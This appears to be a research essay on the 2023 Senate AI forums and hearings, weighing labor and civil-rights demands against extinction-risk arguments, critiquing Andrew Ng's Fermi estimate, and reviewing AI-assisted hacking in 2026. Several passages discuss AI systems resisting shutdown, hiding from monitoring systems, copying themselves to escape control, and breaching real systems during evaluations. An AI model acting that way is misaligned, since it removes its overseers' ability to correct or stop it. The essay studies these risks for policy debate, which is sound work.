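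Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the main counterargument at the same forum. She told Miller that in such cases a bad actor is using a technology, and that existing laws did not disappear when AI arrived. The case partly supports her, because a federal court ordered the calls stopped and later ruled that they broke the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act. But that ruling came in March 2023, more than two years after the election. Hewitt called redress after the fact "woefully insufficient" for disinformation that affects an election, and this is his best argument for making developers prevent harm in advance.

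### What labor asked for

Unions wanted rules for AI too, but they also wanted workers to have a say in whether and how employers used it. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of unions, made this case at the first forum. In a statement that day, she said workers were tired of being "guinea pigs in an AI live experiment" (AFL-CIO, 2023). In a speech on December 1, Shuler (2023) named collective bargaining, partnerships with management and retraining as ways to give workers a voice, with strikes sometimes as a last resort.

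According to NABET-CWA's *CODE-CWA Member Brings Worker Voice to Senate AI Forum*, Shuler also told the first forum about Ed Stackhouse, who checked the quality of Google's search and AI products. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse*, Stackhouse (2023) said he earned $14.50 an hour for work that included judging the accuracy of answers from Google's chatbot, Bard. He advised lawmakers, "don’t trust Google, trust Google workers." His experience matters for safety as well as pay because companies rely on people like him to find a system's mistakes.

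National Nurses United, which represented nearly 225,000 nurses, made the most demanding proposal. Castillo (2023), writing for the workforce forum as the union's executive director, argued that hospitals were using AI to replace the judgment of registered nurses with computer instructions that cheaper staff follow. She described a system that hundreds of hospitals had adopted to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. Outside researchers found that it missed more than 67 percent of cases.

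Bonnie Castillo asked Congress to apply the precautionary principle, under which people take protective measures against a threat before science has fully established cause and effect. Developers and health-care employers would have to prove that an AI system was safe and effective for a specific group of patients before using it on them. They would be liable for its failures, and nurses would have a legal right to override it. She considered these protections insufficient and also wanted nurses to be able to bargain over whether an employer introduced AI.

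Senator Ed Markey submitted the nurses' statement for the record of a public health hearing on November 8, printed as *Senate Hearing 118-209*. An argument from a closed forum thus also entered a committee's formal record.

The Communications Workers of America (CWA) represents call-center staff and journalists, among others. Its president, Claude Cummings Jr., attended the workforce forum, and its secretary-treasurer, Ameenah Salaam, wrote the union's *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. The comments describe a survey of nearly 3,000 call-center members that the union conducted with Cornell and McMaster universities. Most respondents said that software that monitors calls and automatically coaches workers had worsened their stress, but tools that helped them find product information improved job satisfaction. These results support the union's claim that it objected to particular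 uses of AI rather than to the technology as a whole, although a union survey of its own members may not represent call-center workers in general.

Salaam cited the National Eating Disorders Association, which replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot four days after they won certification of their union election. The association soon had to shut the chatbot down because it gave inappropriate answers. Salaam asked for a law requiring employers to bargain with unions over the introduction of AI. She also wanted a ban on abusive surveillance, limits on the data employers collect, and a right to appeal an AI system's decision to a human.

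### Whether the unions discussed extinction

Neither Castillo nor Salaam mentioned extinction. They discussed control, but as a struggle between workers and employers over who decides how a job is done. Other unions also began with the workplace. UNITE HERE (2023), which represents hotel and restaurant workers, first listed algorithmic management, robotics and surveillance as its concerns. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU, 2023) began with electronic monitoring and automated management.

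Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, came closest to the language of catastrophe. In an AFT press release after the first forum, she said AI presented "serious concerns for democracy and humankind," and urged Congress not to leave oversight to the companies that created the technology. Concerns for humankind could include extinction, but she did not use that word.

According to Miller, Matthew Biggs of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers told senators at the national security forum that humans should take part in every decision about national and homeland security. Biggs raised the idea along with other labor issues, such as keeping core government work in-house, but it would also limit one way of losing control of AI.

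Amanda Ballantyne, who directed the AFL-CIO's technology institute, was labor's only representative at the December forum on catastrophic risk, as she had been at the innovation forum. Senator Schumer's office posted no statement from her for the December session, so it is unclear what, if anything, she said there about extinction. The unions' statements are good evidence of their priorities, but they do not show that labor leaders thought human extinction was impossible.

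### Demands the two groups shared

Despite their different reasons, the two groups often asked for similar laws:

| Subject | Civil-rights and labor participants | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Hewitt: check for discrimination and bias before and after release | Bourgon: compulsory tests for dangerous abilities |
| Proof of safety | Castillo: developers and employers prove a system safe for specific patients | Russell: developers prove advanced AI safe, once methods exist |
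| Liability | Hewitt: developers and deployers pay if their products are unsafe | The pause letter: liability for harm that AI causes |
| Voluntary promises | Wiley: companies do not enforce their own rules | Bourgon: voluntary safety policies cannot be relied on |

The civil-rights and catastrophic-risk positions overlap most on who should carry the burden of proof. Hewitt wrote that companies should not make AI tools available "if they are not safe," which is consistent with Russell's position. A coalition could therefore have supported a general law on testing and liability.

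The details would have been harder to agree on. An auditor testing a hiring program for discrimination might compare how it treats equally qualified applicants of different races. Red teaming a frontier model is a different kind of test, and passing one is little evidence of passing the other. A law could therefore require testing and still neglect one group's main concern.

The two movements later cooperated more openly. In 2026, the technology institute that Ballantyne had directed helped lead a letter asking Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, the Future of Life Institute signed the letter after the organizers had delivered it. Its signature shows that concern about extinction was compatible with support for labor's demands, though it does not mean that the Future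 of Life Institute had changed its priorities.

### Where they disagreed

The disagreement was partly about senators' limited time and staff. Bell was right that Congress could legislate on both kinds of risk, but Haven feared that hypothetical scenarios would "distract Congress." A law on workplace surveillance, however, would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

They also differed on how much evidence Congress needed. Haven wanted policy to rest mainly on harms that people could already observe. The safety researchers thought a plausible argument for an irreversible disaster was enough to justify precautions. Castillo's position was closer to theirs than to Haven's on this point, because the precautionary principle tells governments not to wait for complete proof. But her union applied the principle to hospital software with documented failures, which is an easier case than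 a system that does not exist yet.

The deepest disagreement was over whether advanced AI would be a new kind of problem. Haven placed doomsday scenarios on a spectrum with other technological risks and saw no need for "an altogether different, alternative approach to regulation." Bourgon told the same forum that general AI systems would be different, and that "the same playbook we’ve used for the last fifty years" would not work.

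The question between Haven and Bourgon is whether people would get a chance to correct a serious mistake. When a bank's loan program discriminates, investigators can find the pattern, order the bank to stop and compensate the applicants. The applicants suffer harm in the meantime, but the government learns from the failure and can prevent the next one. Haven's plan depends on such learning. If an AI system could resist correction, as Bourgon expected, people might not get another chance to learn after its first serious failure.

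The researchers therefore replied that waiting for stronger evidence could mean waiting too long. Russell's story about Szilard and the chain reaction complicates Haven's nuclear comparison, because the idea behind the bomb came more than a decade before anyone saw what a bomb did to a city. But the physicists could test their theory with experiments in the meantime, whereas the safety researchers had no comparable theory of when an AI system would seek control.

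Russell also tried to shift the burden of proof. After the December forum, he told Miller that people were entitled to be skeptical of the risk if they already knew how to solve the problem, but that nobody in the room had offered a solution. This does not fully answer Haven, since a person can reasonably doubt that a danger exists without knowing how to prevent it. It is a better answer to anyone who accepted that developers might soon build machines more capable than people, because that person would need a reason to expect that humans could keep control of them. Laws on hiring, policing and hospital software would not provide that reason.

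## The case that catastrophic risk was exaggerated

Haven wanted senators to put present harms first but still counted a doomsday scenario among the risks. Other forum participants thought people were exaggerating the scenario itself. Three of them attended the December 6 forum on catastrophic risk: Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who ran the investment company AI Fund; Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Marc Andreessen, who cofounded Casado's firm, attended the October forum on innovation.

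Ng could not see how AI would cause human extinction, and Casado objected that the people predicting it had almost no data. Omaar compared the warnings with an earlier scientific scare that came to nothing. Ng and Casado also argued that fear of AI would lead to rules that damaged open-source software, and that some people spreading that fear stood to gain from it. These arguments do not depend on one another.

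### No plausible path, and little data

Ng wrote in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that he had talked to many of the leading people who worried about extinction and still did not see "any plausible path" to it. He thought most of their arguments came down to "it could happen." He admitted that he could not prove AI would not wipe out humanity, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth would not lead aliens to find and destroy us.

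Ng is right that a lack of disproof is not evidence. But Bengio, Russell and Bourgon had done more than tell senators that catastrophe was possible, and Ng did not address the reasons for thinking that a capable system might resist being switched off. His comparison with aliens also leaves out that several companies were trying to build machines more capable than people, while there was no sign that aliens were coming.

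Ng also offered a psychological explanation for the worry. He quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about a tsunami in California will picture one and then tend to overestimate its probability. Ng thought some AI scientists were making the same mistake. This could explain an inflated estimate, but only if the true probability is low, which is the point in dispute.

Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, complained that people often predicted the end of humanity "with minimal or no data." That was a fair description of the last steps of their argument, but he held his own claims to a lower standard. Safety advocates often called AI models "black boxes" because nobody could explain their reasoning, and Casado told senators that recent advances by the industry had "now solved this problem." He cited no research, and the claim was wrong, as Tegmark's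 statement to the October forum had already made clear.

Andreessen made a more basic objection in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay that he later cited in his statement to the Senate. He argued that AI is not alive and lacks the drives that evolution gave animals, so it is a mistake to imagine it deciding to kill people. Bengio's argument about shutdown, which he gave senators a month after the essay, does not depend on AI having a will to live, because it assumes only that a system has a goal. According to Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023), Andreessen told a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

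Andreessen went further in his October manifesto. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported his argument that because AI might save lives, a pause that allowed preventable deaths would be "a form of murder." Delay does have downsides, and the pause letter contained little about them. But Andreessen did not count the lives AI might take. Ng made the point more carefully, noting that AI could help people respond to pandemics and climate change. He asked policymakers to estimate how much AI lowers some catastrophic risks as well as how much it raises others.

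### An earlier scare

People have often feared new technologies for reasons that turned out to be wrong. Ng referred senators to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects examples, though he conceded that the internet and social media had brought significant harms as well as benefits. Omaar (2023) examined one such case in detail in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*.

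Omaar began with the phrase "God-like AI," which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in the *Financial Times* for a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world around it. She thought such religious language polarized the debate. It reminded her of the "God particle," the popular name for the Higgs boson, which physicists found in 2012 by smashing protons together in the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Some people had feared that the collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Two physicists had written in 2001 that such machines would be "black hole factories" if space has more than three dimensions. The collider did no such damage, and Omaar concluded that halting the research would have been misguided.

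Physicists, however, had a better reason for confidence than a record of false alarms. Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's beams had been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. There is no comparable natural evidence about machines more capable than people. A list of past scares also cannot include an extinction warning that came true, because nobody would have survived to compile it. The record is a reason to be skeptical of technological alarm in general, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular warning is correct.

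Omaar did not treat the collider as proof that AI was safe. She described three hypothetical ways very advanced AI could cause an existential disaster. Developers might accidentally build a harmful system, a terrorist might misuse AI, or AI might destabilize relations between states, for example by helping one nuclear power locate the weapons another would need to retaliate. Experts disagreed about these dangers, she wrote, and policymakers "are unable to know which group is right about the future," so they would have to deal with the potential risks anyway.

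She proposed an institute modeled on the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI). It would agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence, design tests for it, and plan whom to notify if anyone built it. She preferred this to a body like the United Nations' climate panel because she thought research on AI safety was too limited to support a solid consensus.

Such an institute could help settle arguments about how capable a system was. But companies would take part voluntarily, and its warning would come only after one of them had built the system. That would be too late if Bourgon was right that people might be unable to correct the system.

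### Motors and horsepower

Ng thought governments should regulate applications of AI but not the technology itself. A technology, such as an electric motor, can serve many purposes, while an application, such as a blender or an electric car, puts it to a particular use. Likewise, a trained model in a company's data center is "essentially a piece of math," and it becomes an application when engineers use it to build, say, software for medical diagnosis. Regulators know what they want from a medical device and can check whether they are getting it. Ng thought they could not sensibly do this for a motor or a model without considering what people would use it for.

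Ng used the motor analogy to argue against compute thresholds, which apply a rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained such a threshold. Ng acknowledged that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one. But he argued that either could run a dangerous medical device, power machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or drive an armed drone, and that governments regulate those uses instead of motors. In his view, small and large AI models can both give bad medical advice, generate disinformation or control weapons.

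He suggested that the strictness of the rules should depend on what an application does and how many people it reaches. A chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter requirements than a research project with 100, much as large American employers have more workplace-safety obligations than small ones.

The analogy fails where greater capability brings new abilities, because a larger motor only does the same work with more force. Casagrande's older models, for instance, were significantly worse at answering questions about biological weapons. An AI agent also works out for itself how to reach a goal, which a motor does not do. General capability can therefore be a hazard before anyone has turned the model into a product. If developers lose control of a system while training or testing it, a regulator has no application to inspect.

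Something like this happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real computer systems during security evaluations. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These were tests, so a law that covered only finished applications might not have applied.

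Reach is also a poor guide to the worst kinds of misuse. A message board with 100 members cannot spread much disinformation, but if a model could help someone start an epidemic, one malicious user among 100 would be enough to cause one.

Ng made a stronger argument when he called computation a flawed measure of danger, because a model's abilities also depend on how well its developers train it and what tools they connect to it. Supporters of a computation threshold could reply that it only selects models for close testing, and that the tests would identify the dangerous ones.

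### Ng's estimate

Ng thought that appeals to authority and averages of people's opinions were a bad way to judge the risk. He proposed a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks a hard question into easier ones. An analyst lists the steps that a particular catastrophe requires, estimates the probability of each, and multiplies them. His example has three steps, and covers the next 100 years:

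1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%).
2. The other leading systems fail to identify it, raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1%).
3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps with nuclear weapons (less than 1%).

The calculation is 0.1% × 1% × 1%, which gives 1 in 10 million. Ng added that at this rate AI would be expected to cause extinction in about a billion years. That figure assumes the risk stays the same every century, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes so quickly. He described the exercise as hypothetical and called some of his assumptions debatable, but he still believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

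Multiplying the numbers gives the right answer only if each later number is the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. The second number is therefore the chance that other AI systems overlook a leading system that has already gone rogue despite its developers' precautions, rather than an ordinary threat. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so the fault that made one go rogue might also have affected the others. If the others did miss it, the rogue system is probably very capable or very good at hiding, which makes the third step more likely too.

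Ng described the steps in sequence, so he may have meant the later numbers to be conditional on the earlier steps. But his reasons for those numbers describe normal circumstances. He wrote that companies, universities and society were getting better at identifying AI risks, and that nuclear weapons had safeguards.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that advanced AI is far harder to control than Ng thought, and a 99% chance that it is even easier:

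| Step | If AI is hard to control (1% chance) | If AI is easy to control (99% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top system goes rogue | 5% | 0.05% | About 0.1% |
| Other systems fail to stop it | 50% | 0.5% | About 1% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | 50% | 0.5% | About 1% |
| All three | 1.25% | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 8,000 |

On average, each step has almost exactly the probability that Ng gave it. But the chance of all three is about 1,250 times his result, because multiplying the averages doesn't account for the unlikely case in which AI is hard to control and everything goes wrong together. Nearly all of the chance comes from that case.

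Even a perfect calculation would cover only one route to disaster. Bengio also worried that someone might deliberately give a system a destructive goal, or that people might gradually hand over control without any rebellion. Terrorists might use a model to design a virus. The total risk is at least as large as the risk from any one of these routes. Ng recommended similar exercises for other scenarios but did not carry them out.

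The answer also depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who gave the three steps probabilities of 10%, 50% and 10% would get 0.5%, or 1 in 200, which is 50,000 times Ng's figure. Those probabilities are no better supported than his. The method is more useful for locating a disagreement than for producing a number senators could rely on.

An important disagreement between Ng and Bengio was probably over the first step. Ng put its probability below 0.1%, partly because he thought existing systems were already "smart enough to know" that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. Bengio answered that a system might understand what its designers meant and still pursue only what they had specified.

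### Who gains from fear

Ng accepted that some people who warned of catastrophe were sincere, but he named three groups with an incentive to create alarm. Large companies could use alarm to get licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" and keep new competitors out. Nonprofits could raise money to fight "phantoms" they had conjured up. Individuals could gain visibility, which could bring speaker fees.

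He accused the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules that govern them for their own benefit. One way to do this is through rules that impose fixed costs. Microsoft can easily pay for a long safety report, but a start-up might not be able to, and volunteers who give their software away may have no income to pay for it. Casado feared that a few corporations would then control the future of AI and use it to manipulate society or even revise history. Bengio also worried about concentrated power, but he wanted publicly funded laboratories to counter it, while Casado relied on open-source AI.

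Altman's request for licensing in May fits the charge, since he was running the company with the best-known chatbot. But large companies disagreed about licensing, and IBM's chief executive opposed it at the first forum. The charge also does not explain why Bengio and Russell, two professors, warned of catastrophe.

According to Miller, participants at the December forum discussed whether alarm about AI came from genuine fear or from motives such as regulatory capture. Several told her that the group quickly rejected the capture theory. Their accounts are weak evidence against it, because Miller did not name them or report the arguments they had heard, and because of who attended. The group included Ng and Casado, whose written statements both contained the accusation of regulatory capture, and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employers would have benefited if the accusation was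 true.

Russell used the argument about motive against the skeptics. He told Miller that the people who put the probability of doom at zero were "almost perfectly" the same people who had a financial interest in the matter, including those who worked for or invested in AI companies. *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’* (Lazzaro, 2023) had made a similar criticism of the technology industry a week after the first forum. Ng and Casado both had a financial interest, since each worked for a firm that invests in AI companies.

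These arguments about motive do not show how dangerous AI is. An investor might deny the risk to protect an investment, or might have invested because the risk seemed small. Financial interest also does not reliably predict which side someone takes, since Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement while running AI companies. A senator who suspected self-interest had good reason to look for independent evidence, but not to assume the claim was wrong.

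Regulatory capture is a more serious objection to particular laws. Congress could partly address it by exempting small developers, as Ng's own scheme would, without deciding whether AI might cause extinction.

### Open-source software and the defender's advantage

Anyone can read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Casado compared publishing code to peer review, because thousands of people can look for flaws that might stay hidden for years in a private company's product. He also pointed out that academics seldom have the money to build large AI models, so they depend on open ones for research.

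Ng applied the same reasoning to the fear that AI would help criminals find software vulnerabilities. He replied that if vulnerabilities become easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender," who can repair them. He wrote that this was why some of the most secure software was open source, and he expected that releasing AI models openly would also help make them safe. He made one exception, for attackers and defenders with unequal abilities, such as a hostile government using advanced AI against a regional bank. His remedy was to invest in AI-enabled defense.

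Two differences weaken the comparison between open AI models and open-source code. Nobody can read a model's numbers line by line, as programmers can with code. Developers also cannot take back a model they have released, as Amodei warned in July, whereas programmers can publish a fix for faulty code.

### AI and hacking in 2026

Ng's prediction has since been tested, because AI did make flaws much easier to find. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reported that since April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, AI systems had been finding flaws faster than companies and governments could fix them. By November 13, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been disclosed that year, over twice the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its monthly release for July.

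Defenders did benefit. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes radare2, an open-source project that its pseudonymous developer maintains alone as a hobby. In October, Anthropic offered to scan such projects for free. Two weeks after applying, pancake received 372 reports of flaws, with instructions for reproducing each one and no false alarms. The developer had already fixed everything that an OpenAI tool had found earlier in the year. In April, Mozilla released a version of its open-source browser, Firefox, with 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found.

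This is close to what Ng expected, except that repair was much harder than discovery. Mozilla had more than 100 developers working on the problem, while pancake maintained over a million lines of code and had a policy of fixing known flaws within 24 hours. Hendrix and Faler say Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. They also saw signs that rushed patches had contributed to a series of outages in November.

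David Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber agency, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least for a time. According to Martin, he gave two reasons. First, it is easy to check whether an attack has succeeded, because it either gets in or does not, and automated tools work well with such clear signals. Defenders seldom have a signal that clear. Second, defenders have to work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action. At that point, despite months of record patching, observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

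*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a November 24 report, described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers took software that security specialists had designed to test network defenses and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The software then looked for weaknesses in everything the target had connected to the internet and tried to exploit them in quick succession.

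In one case, an attacker named a health-care organization in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in. The AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes, according to Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. Loui told a conference that many attackers were using older models whose safeguards were "easy to overcome."

Much of the November report supports a moderate version of Ng's view. The weaknesses were all familiar, and the NCSC officials thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). CyberScoop reported that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compared the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage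 but also clears away the brush. Organizations that repair their old systems may end up more secure.

But a repair protects only the people who install it. Ng had treated cases where the attacker has better AI than the victim as exceptions, though in the autumn of 2026 they looked more like the norm. On December 5, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, added that the main US civilian cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

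The evidence on open release is mixed. Artex, the attack software that most concerned British officials in November, began as an open-source tool for testing security. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were misusing it within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on October 8. An internet survey up to late November found 8,427 exposed control panels for the tool, 7,596 of which first appeared after its removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but their spread still shows how hard it is to withdraw software that people have already copied.

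An NCSC assessment of the threat up to 2027 concluded that capable open-source models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defense. This does not support Ng's expectation that openness would make AI safe, but closing every model would not have stopped the attackers who bought illegal access to closed models. The success of old, cheap models supports Ng's point that a model's size is a poor measure of the harm people can do with it.

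Meanwhile, the most capable models became better at hacking. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on December 1 that two of them had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had not planted a flaw for them to find. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC also described how defenders could use AI to strengthen their systems and detect threats.

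None of these attacks came close to threatening human survival, and people still chose the targets. But the attacks do bear on the second step of Ng's estimate, in which other AI systems catch a rogue one more than 99% of the time. The attack software of 2026 broke into many organizations even though it was noisy and exploited familiar weaknesses, and a rogue system would have more reason to hide. Martin reported that Chismon thought automated defenses were not yet ready to rely on.

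## How senators and other participants received the extinction argument

Senators could ask witnesses about any topic at the two hearings of Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee, and the transcripts show which senators asked about extinction. Reactions at the forums are harder to judge. The evidence for the December session on doomsday scenarios consists of Schumer's prepared remarks, an attendance list and what participants told a reporter afterwards.

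### May 16: Altman's worst fear

Thirteen senators attended the hearing on May 16, and all spoke. Blumenthal began by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a clone of his voice. He listed harms people had already seen, including disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud by impersonation, and said perhaps the biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power to ordinary people, or like the atom bomb. He thought nobody in the room knew.

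Blumenthal then raised extinction himself but immediately turned to jobs. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he reminded Altman of having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," which he described as his own biggest nightmare in the long term, and asked Altman what his was.

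This was an odd reading of a sentence about humanity's survival, but Altman did not correct it. He answered that AI would have a significant effect on jobs, that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature," and that he was optimistic about the jobs of the future. Christina Montgomery of IBM also talked about jobs.

After giving his own view on jobs, Gary Marcus raised the question of Altman's worst fear, though he said he was not sure he was allowed to. He told the senators that he did not think it was employment, that Altman had never said what it was, and that it was "germane to find out." Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said he feared that the AI industry would do significant harm to the world. He said this could happen in many ways and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

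Even then, Altman did not mention extinction. Blumenthal thanked him and said he hoped other companies would also cooperate with Congress. No senator asked Altman to describe the harm. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later, so he probably did not consider the subject too far-fetched to mention.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to the extinction argument. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might damage the technology by rushing to regulate it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, deliberately or not, to "kill all of us." He then asked each witness for two or three rules.

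Only Altman answered Kennedy's last assumption directly. He proposed tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developers' control. Kennedy asked him to send more information, then asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules and whether he made a lot of money. It is unclear whether Kennedy took the scenario seriously. He may have chosen an extreme case mainly to get plain answers from witnesses who had been speaking in generalities.

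Two other senators touched on the subject. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for a technology with so many uses. When Altman explained that he wanted one for future AGI, she agreed that such systems could cause "major harms" but did not name any. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that nobody could put this genie back in the bottle. Marcus replied that there were "more genies yet to come," such as machines that could improve themselves. Booker then asked why OpenAI had started as a nonprofit.

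Most of the hearing was about topics other than extinction. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about the survival of local newspapers and false information about polling places. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked how OpenAI would pay songwriters. Alex Padilla of California asked how well the models worked in languages other than English, and Peter Welch of Vermont said disinformation was in many ways the biggest threat.

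Late in the session Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk." He did not think the danger had arrived, but he wanted people to plan for it. Altman thought it was right to spend most of the session on current risks, but he also asked for a discussion of more capable systems. Blumenthal answered that the danger from such systems might be closer than many people realized. He said he had talked to Altman privately, so he may have heard more about extinction than the public had.

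Hawley read out the list of potential harms he had been keeping: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to free elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and moved on to the pause letter without waiting for an answer.

No one clearly supported the letter's call for a pause. Marcus, who had signed the letter, told Hawley he had taken it "spiritually, not literally." He was more concerned with stopping companies from releasing unproven systems to 100 million people at once. Altman preferred safety standards to a "calendar-clock pause." Hawley asked whether a pause would help people develop safety protocols, which was the letter's reasoning, but did not endorse one. Blumenthal warned that adversaries would keep moving, and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention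 to how serious the problems were.

Accounts written the same day emphasized subjects other than extinction. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) told its clients that the committee was concerned about intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a press release from the senator's office, put election integrity and company liability in its headline. The Future of Life Institute got a memorandum into the printed record through Blumenthal, but nobody discussed it aloud.

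### July 25: extinction by name

Blumenthal's opening statement ten weeks later was very different. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that people in Connecticut and around the country kept calling AI "scary." He would tell them about cures for diseases, but the science-fiction image of a machine out of control held their attention. He said the witnesses' written testimony reinforced those nightmares, praised it as "objective, fact-based," and named the danger as "potentially even human extinction." He then described an AI system that resists any attempt to turn it off, and one that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened.

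Senator Blumenthal had evidently read Russell's testimony closely, and he quoted Rutherford's "moonshine" remark from it. He also responded to a joke in Russell's opening statement. Russell had said that the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control, and that humanity reacted as if it had received an email from approaching aliens and sent an out-of-office reply. Blumenthal answered that the email was "a siren blaring for everyone to hear."

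Several things could explain the change. The extinction statement, which Altman signed, had come out in between. Blumenthal had also invited different witnesses, all three of whom wrote about loss of control. He still worried about jobs, and said that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs." His first question to the witnesses was about the 2024 election because, he said, nothing focuses the attention of Congress better than an election.

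In his second round of questions, he asked about superhuman AI. He imagined a system that might, on its own, create a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or poison Washington's water supply. He also said all three witnesses agreed such AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away."

They had not agreed on that. Amodei's two to three years applied to the misuse of biology, and he thought truly autonomous systems would take longer. Bengio replied that the timeline was very uncertain. Blumenthal had combined the earliest date for one danger with the severity of another. The mistake was understandable because he was hearing two warnings at once, but it shows that a senator could be convinced by the researchers and still misunderstand them.

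Blumenthal asked whether people could develop countermeasures. Amodei stressed ways to measure the danger, and Bengio wanted nonprofit organizations to work on defenses with allied countries. Russell gave the most detailed reply, comparing AI with nuclear power. He recalled that designers once had to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard later rose to a million years and then to 10 million, because engineers came to understand their materials and designs. He said that understanding of AI systems was still in its infancy.

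Russell also told Blumenthal that investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into start-ups working on AGI, about ten times what the National Science Foundation had for all of science. Government could not match that, so he wanted rules that would make companies spend their own money on safety. If a company had to withdraw a dangerous system until it could show that the problem would never recur, it would have a strong reason to understand the system before releasing it.

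Russell's last suggestion was that computers should run only programs they can verify as safe. Computers normally run any program unless it has been identified as harmful. The change would make it harder for a bad actor to run a rogue AI. Blumenthal had more questions but gave the floor to Hawley, who turned to China and the supply of computer chips.

Later in the hearing, Blumenthal returned to loss of control and asked about "safety brakes" for shutting down an AI system, though he admitted that a model spreading like a virus seemed "a bit like science fiction." His position on the pause proposed in the March letter had not changed since May. Although he believed that AI might cause extinction, he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

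The other senators showed much less interest:

| Senator | Main subjects on July 25 | On extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, chair) | Elections, oversight, foreign competitors, open models | Named extinction; asked about countermeasures and shutting systems down |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) | Big Tech, Taiwan, low-paid foreign workers, personal data | No direct question |
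| Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Fake election material, scams, researchers' access to data | No question |
| Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Privacy, children's safety, musicians | No question |
| Jon Ossoff (Democrat) | None; present, but with no recorded remarks | None |

Hawley described his own nightmare, in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became "basically governments unto themselves." He questioned Amodei about Google's reported $300 million investment in Anthropic and asked whether combining Anthropic's model with Google Search would give Google extraordinary power over people's attention. He then read out the reported pay of contractors in Kenya who had helped filter violent and sexual material for ChatGPT, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour.

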